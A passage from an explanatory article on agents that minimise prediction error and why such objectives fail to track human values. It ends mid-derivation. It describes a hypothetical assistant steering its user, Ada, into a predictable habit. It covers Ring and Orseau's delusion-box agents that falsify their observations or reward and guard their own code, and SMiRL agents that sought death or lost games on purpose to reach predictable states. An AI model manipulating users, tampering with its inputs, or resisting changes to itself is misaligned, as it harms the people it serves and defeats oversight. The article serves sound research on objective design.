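# Agents that minimise error, and the problem of defining an objective that tracks human values

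## What prediction error, goals and human values mean here

Prediction error is the gap between what a system predicted and what it then observed. Engineers build most machine-learning models by adjusting them until this gap is small on a set of examples. *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction* (2025) describes predictive processing, a theory of the brain, as the view that cognition follows a single imperative to keep prediction error low on average. An error-minimising agent is a system that chooses its actions, as well as its beliefs, to lower its expected prediction error.

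Agents that minimise prediction error matter for AI safety because what they predict might be what people want. A small error would then look like understanding, and an agent working to reduce it would look like it was working to understand people. Whether it is actually working to understand them depends on what the error measures, which process reduces it, and how that process does so.

### Measuring an error

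If a weather forecaster predicts a high of 22 °C and the actual high is 19 °C, the squared error is (22 − 19)² = 9. Squaring treats overestimates and underestimates alike and penalises large errors heavily. One error of 6 degrees scores 36, while two errors of 3 degrees score a total of 18.

Log loss scores a probability forecast by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If she gives rain an 80% chance and it rains, her loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it stays dry, her loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, because she gave that outcome a 20% chance. If she says rain is certain and it stays dry, her loss is infinite. Squared error also works for probabilities if rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0. Her 80% forecast then scores 0.04 on a wet day and 0.64 on a dry one.

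Both measures are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honest probabilities, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome. Suppose the real chance of rain is 70%. A forecast of 70% has an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 80% raises the expected error to 0.22, and claiming that rain is certain raises it to 0.30.

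The honest forecaster still has an error of 0.21, which more skill can't reduce without more information. This minimum error is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of rain. It is 0.25 when the chance of rain is 50%, and about 0.01 when the chance is 99% or 1%. Because the minimum depends on the weather, a forecaster in a desert will have a lower error than an equally good one on a coast with changeable weather.

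### Three ways to make the error smaller

The ordinary way to reduce prediction error is to change the model. The forecaster notices that west winds bring more rain than she had assumed, corrects for it, and predicts more accurately. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes the brain's version as perceptual inference, in which the brain adopts a new hypothesis about the cause of its sensory input. Philosophers call this a mind-to-world direction of fit, meaning that when the two differ, the mind changes to match the world.

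If the forecaster also had an aircraft and the means to seed clouds, and seeding worked, she could forecast rain and then make it rain. She would be changing the weather to match her forecast instead of revising the forecast. Active inference, which extends predictive processing to action, explains ordinary bodily movement in the same way. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* treats an intended movement as a prediction of how the body will feel while making it, which the reflexes then make true.

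She could also change what she observes without changing the weather, for example by holding a hose over the rain gauge or reading it only on days when she feels sure of the result. Her error would fall because she calculates it from the readings, but the weather and her model would stay the same. An extreme case is the delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Changing what one observes can also improve the evidence, as when someone walks to the window for a better look at the sky. It becomes a problem when a system chooses evidence because it agrees with the forecast.

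Work on predictive processing tends to describe only two ways to reduce prediction error, perception and action, and to class both the aircraft and the hose as action. The difference between them matters here because only the aircraft produces rain for a farmer who needs it.

### Three places where an error can sit

An ordinary computer forecast comes from a model that a training program has fitted to past weather. The program repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the records, computes an error figure called the training loss, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower it. The loss guides the fitting, but it need not appear anywhere in the model's workings. After the fitting ends, the model still turns pressure and humidity readings into a chance of rain, even if nobody computes the loss again.

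The forecaster with the aircraft, by contrast, acts to reduce her error. She compares her possible actions and picks the one she expects to give the smallest error. *AI alignment solution highly performing reward free agents*, a forum post on AI design, makes the same distinction between two kinds of prediction model. A non-agentic model gives the answer most likely to be correct and doesn't try to influence the world by giving it. An agentic model reduces its error by any means available, including influencing the outcome.

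A thermostat also has an error. If its dial is set to 22 °C and the room is at 19 °C, the 3-degree gap switches on the heating. The arithmetic is the same as on the forecaster's bad day, but she would respond by revising her forecast, and a thermostat cannot revise its dial setting. That setting is a set point, a reference value that a controller does not revise and towards which it moves the world. *Permutation Entropy as a Universal Disorder Criterion* suggests that any set point can also be read as a prediction, so that 22 °C is a forecast of the room's temperature if the system keeps running. This reading is harmless as long as one remembers that no evidence can overturn the forecast. Active inference does the same when it represents goals as prior preferences, which are fixed probability distributions over what the agent will observe.

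A model that engineers trained to have low error does not necessarily try to have low error. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes this argument about reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and numerical reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that the trained system need not care about reward at all. He extends the argument to loss signals. He uses evolution as an example of the general gap, because it selected for leaving descendants but did not produce creatures whose overriding aim is to leave descendants.

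Some terms for this gap come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The base objective is the one that training optimises. A trained model may itself search for answers that do well on an objective of its own. Such a model is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the two objectives have to agree only on the training data. An image classifier can likewise learn the rule "white means dog" if that rule works on every picture it trains on.

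There is also a more mundane shortfall. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a trained model almost surely fails to reach the best possible score even on a perfectly specified objective, because its capacity, data and computing power are limited. This concerns how low the error gets and leaves open what, if anything, the model pursues.

A trained model may still seek a low error or a high reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner, writing later as TurnTrout, considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models now learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still does not expect such pursuit to arise spontaneously. A model's training loss therefore does not determine whether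 the model seeks to lower its error.

### Goals and expected utility

A goal-directed agent chooses actions for their expected value under a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is. For each available action *a*, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome given *a*, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

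It then takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose rain is worth 10 to the farmer, a dry day is worth 0, and a seeding flight costs 2. Rain has a 30% chance without the flight and a 60% chance with it. An agent working for the farmer compares the expected value without seeding, 0.3 × 10 = 3, with the expected value with it, 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4, and chooses to seed. An error-minimising agent compares the expected squared error of its best forecast in each case, which is 0.21 without seeding and 0.24 with it, and chooses not to seed. If the aircraft could also disperse clouds and cut the chance of rain to 5%, the expected error would fall to about 0.05, so the error-minimising agent would disperse the clouds and the farmer would lose the crop.

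Both agents fit the same formula if "minus the prediction error" is called a utility. But the farmer's agent assigns utility to the weather itself, while the other agent assigns it only to the match between a forecast and a reading. Fully predictable rain and fully predictable drought would therefore have the same utility for the second agent.

Many systems belong to neither kind. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah points out that an algorithm can select actions without searching through them and rating their consequences, and that even a highly intelligent system need not have goals. He still thinks advanced systems would quite likely be goal-directed by default, because of economic efficiency. The plain computer forecast is a simple example of a system that outputs a number without comparing consequences.

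### Human values and the evidence for them

Human values are what people want or would endorse on reflection, as distinct from what they do, say or click. For example, a man watches videos until two in the morning, tells a friend he would like to be asleep by eleven, and gives the video app five stars. His behaviour, statement and rating give conflicting evidence about his values. His values influenced all three, but so did habit, tiredness, politeness and the way the app worded its question.

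Inferring a person's values from such evidence requires assuming that the person acts sensibly on their beliefs. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the assumption of instrumental rationality. When a woman picks up an umbrella, an observer concludes that she wants to stay dry. That conclusion holds only if she expects rain and acts sensibly on that expectation, and it fails if she is returning the umbrella to a neighbour. The paper also applies the assumption to how values relate to each other. People hold some values intrinsically, for their own sake, and others instrumentally, because they serve something else. The woman may want to stay dry only because she dislikes being ill. An observer who knows the deeper value can predict many of the shallower ones, including some that she has never expressed.

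Brain data would not obviously help to identify a person's values. One commenter on Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) notes that somebody would still have to decide how to interpret the data. Another says he identifies with the life goals he holds on reflection much more than with what an observer would infer from watching him in different surroundings, such as a liking for comfort and esteem. Shah grants that even reflective goals may depend on which arguments a person happens to hear.

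The definition therefore does not imply that values are tidy or fixed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that the standard methods, despite their technical differences, assume that one objective can represent a person's preferences and that its authority does not change over time. These assumptions are harder to justify when the system observing a person can also affect them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) lists autonomous agents altering human values among the risks that motivate the field.

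### An error about values

Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should infer what people value from evidence, because, as Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection*, writing values directly into a machine is very hard and leaves room for damaging mistakes. In Daniel Dewey's 2011 version, quoted in the reference entry *Value Learning*, the agent considers many possible utility functions, gives each a probability based on its interactions so far, and acts on the expected value across them all.

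Designers who tell an agent to minimise its error about what people value face a difficulty that Shah regards as one of definition, which would remain even with unlimited computing power and unlimited access to human behaviour. No instrument measures what a person values, so the agent has to compare its prediction with some record, such as a choice, an answer, a rating, or the output of a reward model (a function fitted to human judgements and then used to score an AI system's behaviour). If *v* is what the person values, *y* is the record and *ŷ* is the prediction, the designers care about the distance from *ŷ* to *v*, but the agent can compute only the distance from *ŷ* to *y*.

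An office worker drinks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on the rest. The lowest error a system that knows only this can reach is 0.21, the same as the forecaster's. If the error is a training loss on a fixed log of past mornings, the training program can only improve the model, perhaps by learning that she drinks coffee after a bad night. An agent that acts to reduce its error could learn this too, but it could also bring the error to zero by emptying the coffee tin or by entering "tea" in the log whatever she drank.

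## What an agent does when its objective is its own prediction error

An agent needs control over its own inputs to falsify a record of what a person does, but it could change what the person does with only the ordinary influence a household assistant would have.

### An assistant that predicts Ada's evenings

Suppose an assistant predicts each afternoon whether Ada will see friends that evening or stay in and paint. It also manages her diary, so it can influence which she does. Left alone, she sees friends on 60% of evenings and paints on the other 40%, a varied life that is worth 8 to her. The assistant could instead book her into a fixed routine that she would keep on 95% of evenings, which would be worth 5 to her. It could also nag her into staying in on 99% of evenings, which would be worth 1.

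The assistant scores itself by log loss, here with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is the bit and forecasting a fair coin costs 1 bit. For the varied life the best forecast is 60/40, and its expected loss is

−0.6 × log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971 bits

| Ada's evenings | Split | Expected log loss (bits) | Worth to Ada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied life | 60/40 | 0.971 | 8 |
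| Fixed routine | 95/5 | 0.286 | 5 |
| Induced habit | 99/1 | 0.081 | 1 |

An error-minimising assistant induces the habit, while an assistant that maximised the value to Ada would not interfere with her evenings. The error minimiser's forecasts are calibrated, since it gives her a 99% chance of staying in and she stays in 99% of the time. The value to Ada, in the last column of the table, does not affect its choice. If she loved staying in, so that the habit was worth 8 to her, the assistant would do the same thing and she would be delighted.

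The assistant could also lower its error by getting to know Ada. It might learn that she paints after stressful days and sees friends when the weather is good. If it learned enough to predict every evening with 90% confidence, and was right that often, its loss would fall from 0.971 to 0.469 bits because it understood her better. The fixed routine gives a lower loss, 0.286 bits, and requires no understanding of her. To match the induced habit through understanding alone, the assistant would have to predict each of her free evenings with 99% confidence.

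### The delusion box

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out what happens when an agent can also falsify the record. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, start from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment it might be in. The agent takes an action *a*, receives an observation *o*, and adds both to its history *h*. Its beliefs are a probability distribution ρ over environments, which also gives it a probability for each possible next observation. It chooses actions by three rules, slightly simplified here:

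chosen action = the *a* with the highest *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = Σ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*), summed over all observations *o*

*v*(*h*) = *w* × *u*(*h*) + the highest *v*(*ha*) over all actions *a*

The value of an action is the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by the probability the agent assigns to each. The value of a history is its current utility *u*, multiplied by a weight *w* for how much that moment counts, plus the value of the best next action. Applying these two rules repeatedly extends the expected-utility formula over time, so the agent looks ahead through every future it thinks possible.

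Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. Each step's utility has a weight of 1 for a fixed number of future steps and 0 after that, so the agent maximises the number of correct predictions it expects to make over that period. By this cruder score, the assistant would earn 60, 95 and 99 points per hundred evenings in Ada's three lives.

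The delusion box sits between the agent and its environment. Each of the agent's actions consists of a move in the real environment and a program for the box. The box runs the program on the real observation and passes the result to the agent as its observation. The initial program leaves observations unchanged.

The argument that the prediction-seeking agent will use the box depends on how quickly it can learn. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the environments still in play, measured by their probability. If the agent gave the true environment a starting probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, learning it could therefore cost about 1,000 mistakes. Many different environments contain a delusion box, so the probability that there is a box of some kind is much higher, say 2⁻²⁰, and learning that much costs only about 20 mistakes. Once the agent believes in the box, it programs it to emit a predictable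 sequence, such as an endless run of zeros. The real observations might have caused hundreds more mistakes, and they no longer reach it. (The two probabilities are invented for illustration; the argument needs only the second to be larger.)

Ring and Orseau call this a "statement" supported by an "argument", and reserve "theorem" and "proof" for stricter results. They also assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that a box exists. They establish an incentive in an idealised agent, which is a weaker claim than a forecast about any existing machine.

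### Agents that seek reward, goals or knowledge

Ring and Orseau compare the prediction-seeker with three other agents that follow the same rules and differ only in their utilities and weights.

| Agent | Source of utility | Uses the box? | What it still observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal that arrives with each observation | Yes | Everything except the true reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy its goal | Yes | Only what the box emits |
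| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | Yes | Only what the box emits |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently | The real environment |

The reward-seeking agent sets the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It does this, at the latest, once it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − *r*) to a box existing, where *r* is the average reward it expects to earn without using one. If *r* is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. The agent only needs to overwrite its reward, so it can keep observing the world.

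The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when it reaches its goal, and the weight on that utility halves with every step of delay. Its goal is a function of its observations, so observations produced by the box can satisfy it. If reaching the goal takes ten steps without the box and three with it, the agent will use the box as soon as it gives the box's existence a probability above 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%. Similarly, a farmer's agent with the goal "the rain gauge reads 10 mm" would fill the gauge with a hose, although its objective doesn't involve prediction. Objectives other than prediction error can therefore fail in the same way. All three agents that use the box get their utility from something the box can supply, and one proposed remedy is to define utility on the agent's model of the world instead.

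The knowledge-seeking agent gets its utility from learning, which it measures by how much probability its observations have ruled out. Observations that the agent has programmed itself rule out nothing about the outside world, so it gains nothing from a box that emits zeros. Ring and Orseau make this argument for an agent that already knows which actions will be informative, and expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, because it is the only one of the four agents that behaves as designed. However, its objective includes only learning, so a knowledge-seeking assistant might well run experiments on Ada.

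In a further version, the environment can also read and rewrite the agent's code. This threatens agents that use the box, because a rewritten agent might stop using it. Under simplifying assumptions, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its own code intact. The prediction-seeking agent must also protect its code to keep making correct predictions, but the box prevents it from seeing threats. Looking outside the box would help it survive but would also cause prediction errors.

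### The dark room

An agent can get dull observations without a delusion box by going somewhere dull. This is the dark-room problem, an old objection to theories on which the brain minimises prediction error. A dark, silent room is extremely predictable, so an animal that aimed only to minimise prediction error should find one and stay there, but animals generally don't.

The objection is to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things keep surprise low over time. Surprise here means the log loss of the creature's model on what it senses. A creature could not compute surprise itself, but it could compute free energy, which is an upper bound on surprise. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection as a three-way conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*.

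Friston responds by separating two quantities. H(*s*) is the variability of the sensations, and a dark room makes it low. H(*s*|*m*) is the average surprise of those sensations to a creature with model *m*, and a dark room may make it very high. Suppose a creature's model gives light a 99% chance at any moment and darkness 1%. Each moment of darkness carries 6.64 bits of surprise and each moment of light only 0.014, so the creature leaves the room. Cave-dwelling species have different models and stay in the dark. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* therefore calls the problem a misapprehension about the word "surprise".

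The arithmetic assumes that the creature's model stays fixed. If the creature can learn from experience, after a few days in the room it will give darkness a 99% chance, and staying will produce 0.014 bits of surprise a moment. To explain why the creature leaves, we have to assume that it keeps expecting light despite the evidence of the dark.

Christopher Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, has a related worry that the theory permits almost any behaviour unless it specifies how an agent assigns probabilities, since surprise depends on them. He imagines several camera robots at a football match, all built to minimise surprise, with a blob of pink pixels in view. One expects images to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. Another expects fine texture, and wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. A third understands the world much as people do, recognises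 a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Friston replies that only one of these robots would have the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Andy Clark, the philosopher, objects that this assumes the robot has a particular job and that the average is taken over a particular period.

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. Following the philosopher Colin Klein, they point out that hunger will not drive a pure error minimiser out of the room, because hunger there is easy to predict. It gets steadily worse and then the occupant dies. They accept that a built-in prediction such as "I don't linger in dark rooms" would get the agent out, but they object that such predictions can explain anything. One could say that people dance because they predict that they will not stand still, and give to charity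 because they predict good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare this to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticised for making the word "reinforcement" meaningless.

They also doubt that the necessary predictions could be immune to evidence. A thirsty person who predicts "I drink when I'm thirsty" can remove the error by drinking or by predicting that she will not drink after all. If she could never revise the prediction, she could not fast or go on hunger strike.

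Sander Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark replied in *Controlled Optimism* that predictions differ in precision, meaning the confidence the agent gives them. An animal's confident prediction of adequate blood sugar persists despite evidence of a famine and leads it to forage. In a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations temporarily have higher precision than expectations about the body. On their account, predictions are optimistic, and the agent learns which to act on and which to revise.

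Seth, Millidge and colleagues offer a second reply in *Curious Inferences*. To keep its error low over the long term, they argue, an agent has to reduce its uncertainty about the world now, even if exploring temporarily raises its error. The quantity it minimises, expected free energy, includes a term that rewards expected information gain, which leads the agent to leave the room.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone imagine the dark room with an intravenous drip and a thermostat, so that it meets every optimistic prediction about the body, and still doubt that anyone would stay. They add that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what somebody wants, so the theory again depends on the desires it was meant to do without. Pessimistic predictions are a further problem, because a man who expects to drink too much tonight may leave his cash at home, whereas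 an agent driven to fulfil its predictions should drink. In response to the appeal to long-run learning, they ask how long the long run is, and give the example of a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip of a lifetime.

Klein, in a reply, sides with Sun and Firestone on motivation. The dispute about human psychology remains open, and both sides have a point. The theory can accommodate creatures that leave the room by crediting them with expectations that function as desires. It is less controversial that, when designing a machine, the objective of keeping error low does not determine whether the machine stays in the room. That depends on which expectations the designer has protected from revision, and active inference supplies these as prior preferences. The information-seeking term also helps, but only while there is something left to learn, and it doesn't measure whether what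 the machine learns matters to anyone.

### Agents trained to avoid surprise

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained agents to minimise surprise in video games and robot simulations, with no other reward. During each episode, the agent keeps a running estimate of how likely each state is, based on the states it has already encountered. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the state it has just reached, so familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. In Tetris, the agent makes a separate estimate for each square of the board. If a square has been full 10% of the time, finding it empty contributes ln 0.9, or −0.11, to the reward, and finding it full contributes ln 0.1, or −2.30.

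Berseth and colleagues chose environments that grow disorderly if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, pieces keep falling and fill the board, so the agent must clear rows to keep the board looking familiar. After 3,000 rounds of training on a small version of the game, the agents played almost perfectly and without losing, about as well as agents trained on the game's penalty for losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, they learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the experimenters threw boxes at it. The game results are averages over 6 training runs and the humanoid results over 12. Novelty-seeking agents, which the researchers trained for comparison, piled up increasingly strange patterns of blocks and threw the humanoid off the cliff.

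Some of the agents also accepted more surprise at first in order to have less later. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the doors to a safe room changed position every episode. Agents that received an extra bonus for exploring learned to search for the doors, which raised their surprise early in the episode and lowered it for the rest. Agents without the bonus did not explore well enough to find the room. This supports the reply that long-run error minimisers will sometimes leave a dark room, though here the searching led to a safe room where little happens.

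The good results depend on the reward suiting the game. To check whether it did, Berseth and colleagues compared the entropy (a measure of variety) of the agents' states with that of a player acting at random. The surprise minimisers lowered entropy by 11.9 in *Tetris* and 43.1 in one of the *Doom* scenarios. In the Atari game *Berzerk* they lowered it by only 2.9, within the margin of error, and in *River Raid* it was higher than in random play. The researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens to a player who does nothing and a surprise minimiser can therefore stay still.

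An appendix to the same paper describes behaviour closer to the dark room. In the Doom scenarios, the agents learned to get killed as quickly as possible, because each new episode returned them to a familiar, predictable opening scene. The researchers had to make the player invulnerable during training. In Tetris, the agents stacked pieces into a single tower to finish early, until the researchers changed the simulation so that a lost game cleared the board and the episode continued. The agents became good players after these changes removed the benefit of losing.

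Surprise can also serve as one term in a larger reward. Berseth and colleagues added it to the ordinary game reward and found that agents learned faster, especially on the harder tasks. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did the same for an agent that sets energy prices. Energy use became steadier than with the ordinary reward alone when the surprise term had a weight of about 0.12.

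The size of such a weight matters a great deal when the agent is predicting a person. Suppose Ada's assistant maximises the worth of her evenings minus *k* times its log loss. When *k* is below about 4.4, the assistant leaves her varied life alone. Between 4.4 and about 19.5 it puts her on the fixed routine, and above that it induces the habit. A designer who thought of the loss term as a harmless aid to learning would have no reason to notice these thresholds, because the loss itself does not show where they are.

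### Agents trained to seek surprise

Curiosity agents have the opposite reward, which is higher when their predictions are worse. This is meant to send the agent to places it doesn't yet understand, where it will learn something. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this reward alone, with no game score or other reward, in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agent predicts features of the next screen from the current one and its own action, and its reward is the squared error of that prediction.

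Curious agents collected more points than random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on which features they predicted, although their training didn't use points. One got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros*. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at placing new things along the path to success, so seeking novelty often leads to playing well. In games where it doesn't, curious agents sometimes did worse than random ones.

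The curious agents also avoided dying, although they were not rewarded for staying alive. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it earned them little reward. Berseth and colleagues' agents, which were not rewarded for survival either, sought death in Doom because of the same predictability.

Curiosity fails when an environment contains something unpredictable. Even with a perfect model, the agent's error at a random event stays high, so it earns reward there indefinitely without learning anything. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined television that changes channel at random. Burda and colleagues had not seen the effect in ordinary games, so they set out to produce it in a nine-room maze with a reward in the last room. Agents without curiosity never found the reward, while curious agents typically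 learned to reach it every time. When the maze also contained a television and agents could change the channel, learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently if the experiment ran for long enough.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Jürgen Schmidhuber used prediction error as a reward in 1991 and proposed a way to deal with the television problem the same year, which was to reward a fall in error over time instead. Later researchers had agents predict only what they could affect, but Burda and colleagues' maze showed that this fails when the agent controls the television. Other methods try to separate error that learning could remove from error that it could not. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) does this by adding to the agent's model a representation of the noise in each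 outcome, formed after the outcome has occurred.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) returns to Schmidhuber's idea and rewards improvement in cumulative prediction error. Its test world is a grid of 900 squares. Half of them have a fixed pattern, and the other half show 200 new random black or white pixels on every visit. The best forecast for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, which is always wrong by 0.5. The error on a random square therefore can never fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for raw error would keep receiving at least 7.07 on every visit to a random square, while one rewarded for improvement gets nothing more from those squares once its forecasts have settled at halfway. The paper's measure of success is how well agents have learned the 450 fixed squares after 35,000 steps.

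Rewarding prediction error instead of penalising it does not make the objective track what people value. A curious assistant, which is rewarded for error, would choose Ada's varied life, which she also prefers, because its expected error there is 0.971 bits. But if it could get her to decide each evening by tossing a coin, its expected error would rise to 1 bit, and it would prefer that regardless of whether it was good for her. An assistant rewarded for improving its predictions would have no reason to introduce the coin, since it could not learn to predict the tosses, but it would also gain nothing more from observing Ada once it had learned her habits.

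### An agent that seeks good surprises

A newer proposal, *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025), suggests that an agent whose goals nobody supplies choose goals that maximise its expected prediction error. Here the error is in predicting reward, and it is positive when the reward is higher than the agent expected and negative when it is lower. The agent therefore does not minimise error. It also differs from a curiosity agent, because a lower reward than expected counts against a goal.

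At each step the error is the reward received, plus the agent's (discounted) estimate of what the next state is worth, minus its estimate of what the current state was worth. When these errors are added up over time, the estimates for all the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

*U* = *V* − *V̂*

where *V* is the true expected reward of pursuing the goal and *V̂* is the agent's own estimate of it. The derivation holds the estimate fixed while the agent chooses. For a given goal this makes no difference to behaviour, since subtracting a constant leaves the best plan unchanged. The choice between goals does change, because the agent favours goals that it underestimates. Once it knows exactly what a goal is worth, *U* is zero and the goal has no further pull. Someone who has solved a maze, in Gershman's example, does not hang around at the exit to relive the victory.

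Gershman finds the same pattern in people. They get used to good fortune, prefer pay that rises over time, and choose tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. His account of why people avoid unwelcome information gets a sign wrong. He says the expected error is positive when the agent's estimates are too high, but the formula makes it negative. His prediction still follows once the sign is corrected, because an agent that expects bad news has a reason to put it off. Gershman says the proposal has not yet been worked out as a practical algorithm.

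If the reward were the worth of Ada's evenings, such an assistant would at least be using the right quantity, but it could still choose the worse option. Suppose it knows that her varied life is worth 8, and wrongly believes that the fixed routine is worth 3 when it is worth 5. Its objective, *U*, is actual worth minus predicted worth, so the varied life scores 8 − 8 = 0 and the routine scores 5 − 3 = 2, and the assistant chooses the routine. Gershman also considers a mixed objective that gives some weight to the worth itself, *V*. With equal weights on *V* and *U*, the varied life scores 4 and the routine 3.5, so the assistant chooses the varied life.

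## How a fixed prediction works as a goal

In the dark-room debate, an animal leaves the room because it keeps expecting light despite the evidence of darkness. If evidence cannot change a prediction, an agent can remove the error only by changing what happens or what it observes, so the prediction works as a goal. Engineers and physiologists described this mechanism decades before active inference.

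### Purpose as negative feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed an account of purpose that covers both machines and animals. On their account, a purposeful system moves towards some final condition. They were most interested in systems whose behaviour is "controlled by the margin of error" between their present state and that condition. Engineers call this negative feedback, because signals from the goal restrain movements that would otherwise overshoot it. A torpedo that homes in on its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock is designed for a purpose but is not itself purposeful, because its hands do not move towards any final condition.

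Teleology, the explanation of behaviour by its purpose, had a poor reputation because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. On this account, the present error steers the torpedo, so nothing in the future has to act on it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the idea to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an unsuccessful device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

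How strongly a controller responds to an error also matters. Suppose a controller with both heating and cooling has a set point of 22 °C, and the room is at 19 °C. If the controller corrects half the gap at each step, the room goes to 20.5 °C, then 21.25 °C, and settles near 22 °C. If it corrects by two and a half times the gap, the room goes to 26.5 °C, then 15.25 °C, and the swings keep growing. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses its target in this way. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

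A cat chasing a mouse, another of their examples, has two errors to reduce. It runs towards where it expects the mouse to be, and if the mouse turns, the cat revises that forecast. The distance between the cat and the mouse is also an error, but the cat reduces it by running.

### Expected free energy

Active inference expresses both errors as probabilities. The agent has a forecast *q*(*o* | π), which gives the probability of each observation *o* if it follows the plan π, and which it revises as it learns. It also has a prior preference *p*(*o*), which it does not revise. A plan here is a sequence of actions over time, which *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) and most of the literature call a policy. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy and favours plans with low scores:

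*G*(π) = KL[*q*(*o* | π) ‖ *p*(*o*)] + E[H(*o* | *s*)]

The first term is the risk. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL[*q* ‖ *p*] = Σ *q*(*o*) × ln(*q*(*o*) / *p*(*o*))

Risk is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when a plan makes something likely that the preference makes rare. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. When a plan makes one outcome certain, its risk is the surprise of that outcome under the preference, so the dark-room creature's surprise of 6.64 bits at a moment of darkness becomes a risk of 4.61 nats.

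The second term is the ambiguity, which is how uncertain the observation would remain even if the agent knew the true state of the world, *s*. The agent averages this over the states that the plan might lead to. A thermometer that is right 99% of the time about whether a room is warm or cold has an ambiguity of 0.056 nats. A broken one that shows either reading at random has 0.693 nats, the maximum for two readings. If two plans have equal risk, the agent picks the one that uses the working thermometer. For the same reason, an assistant that could either ask people what they want or read a meter would treat the vagueness of their answers as a reason not to ask.

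*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) gives a version with a third term, novelty, which favours plans from which the agent expects to learn more about the parameters of its own model.

Only the risk term contains the goal. As written above, the goal is about observations, so an agent with a delusion box could satisfy it without changing anything outside the box. Some versions define the goal over states of the world instead. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) allows one kind of goal to replace the other when the agent's inferences from observations to states are nearly exact.

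### Converting a preference into a utility

The risk splits into two parts:

KL[*q* ‖ *p*] = −H(*q*) − E*q*[ln *p*(*o*)]

H(*q*) is the entropy of the forecast, and E*q* is an average weighted by the forecast. Suppose a designer has a utility function *u* and builds the preference from it:

*p*(*o*) = exp(*u*(*o*) / *b*) / *Z*

Here *b* is a positive number that the designer chooses, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. It follows that ln *p*(*o*) = *u*(*o*)/*b* − ln *Z*. Substituting this into the risk and multiplying by *b* gives

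*b* × KL[*q* ‖ *p*] = −(E*q*[*u*(*o*)] + *b* × H(*q*)) + *b* × ln *Z*

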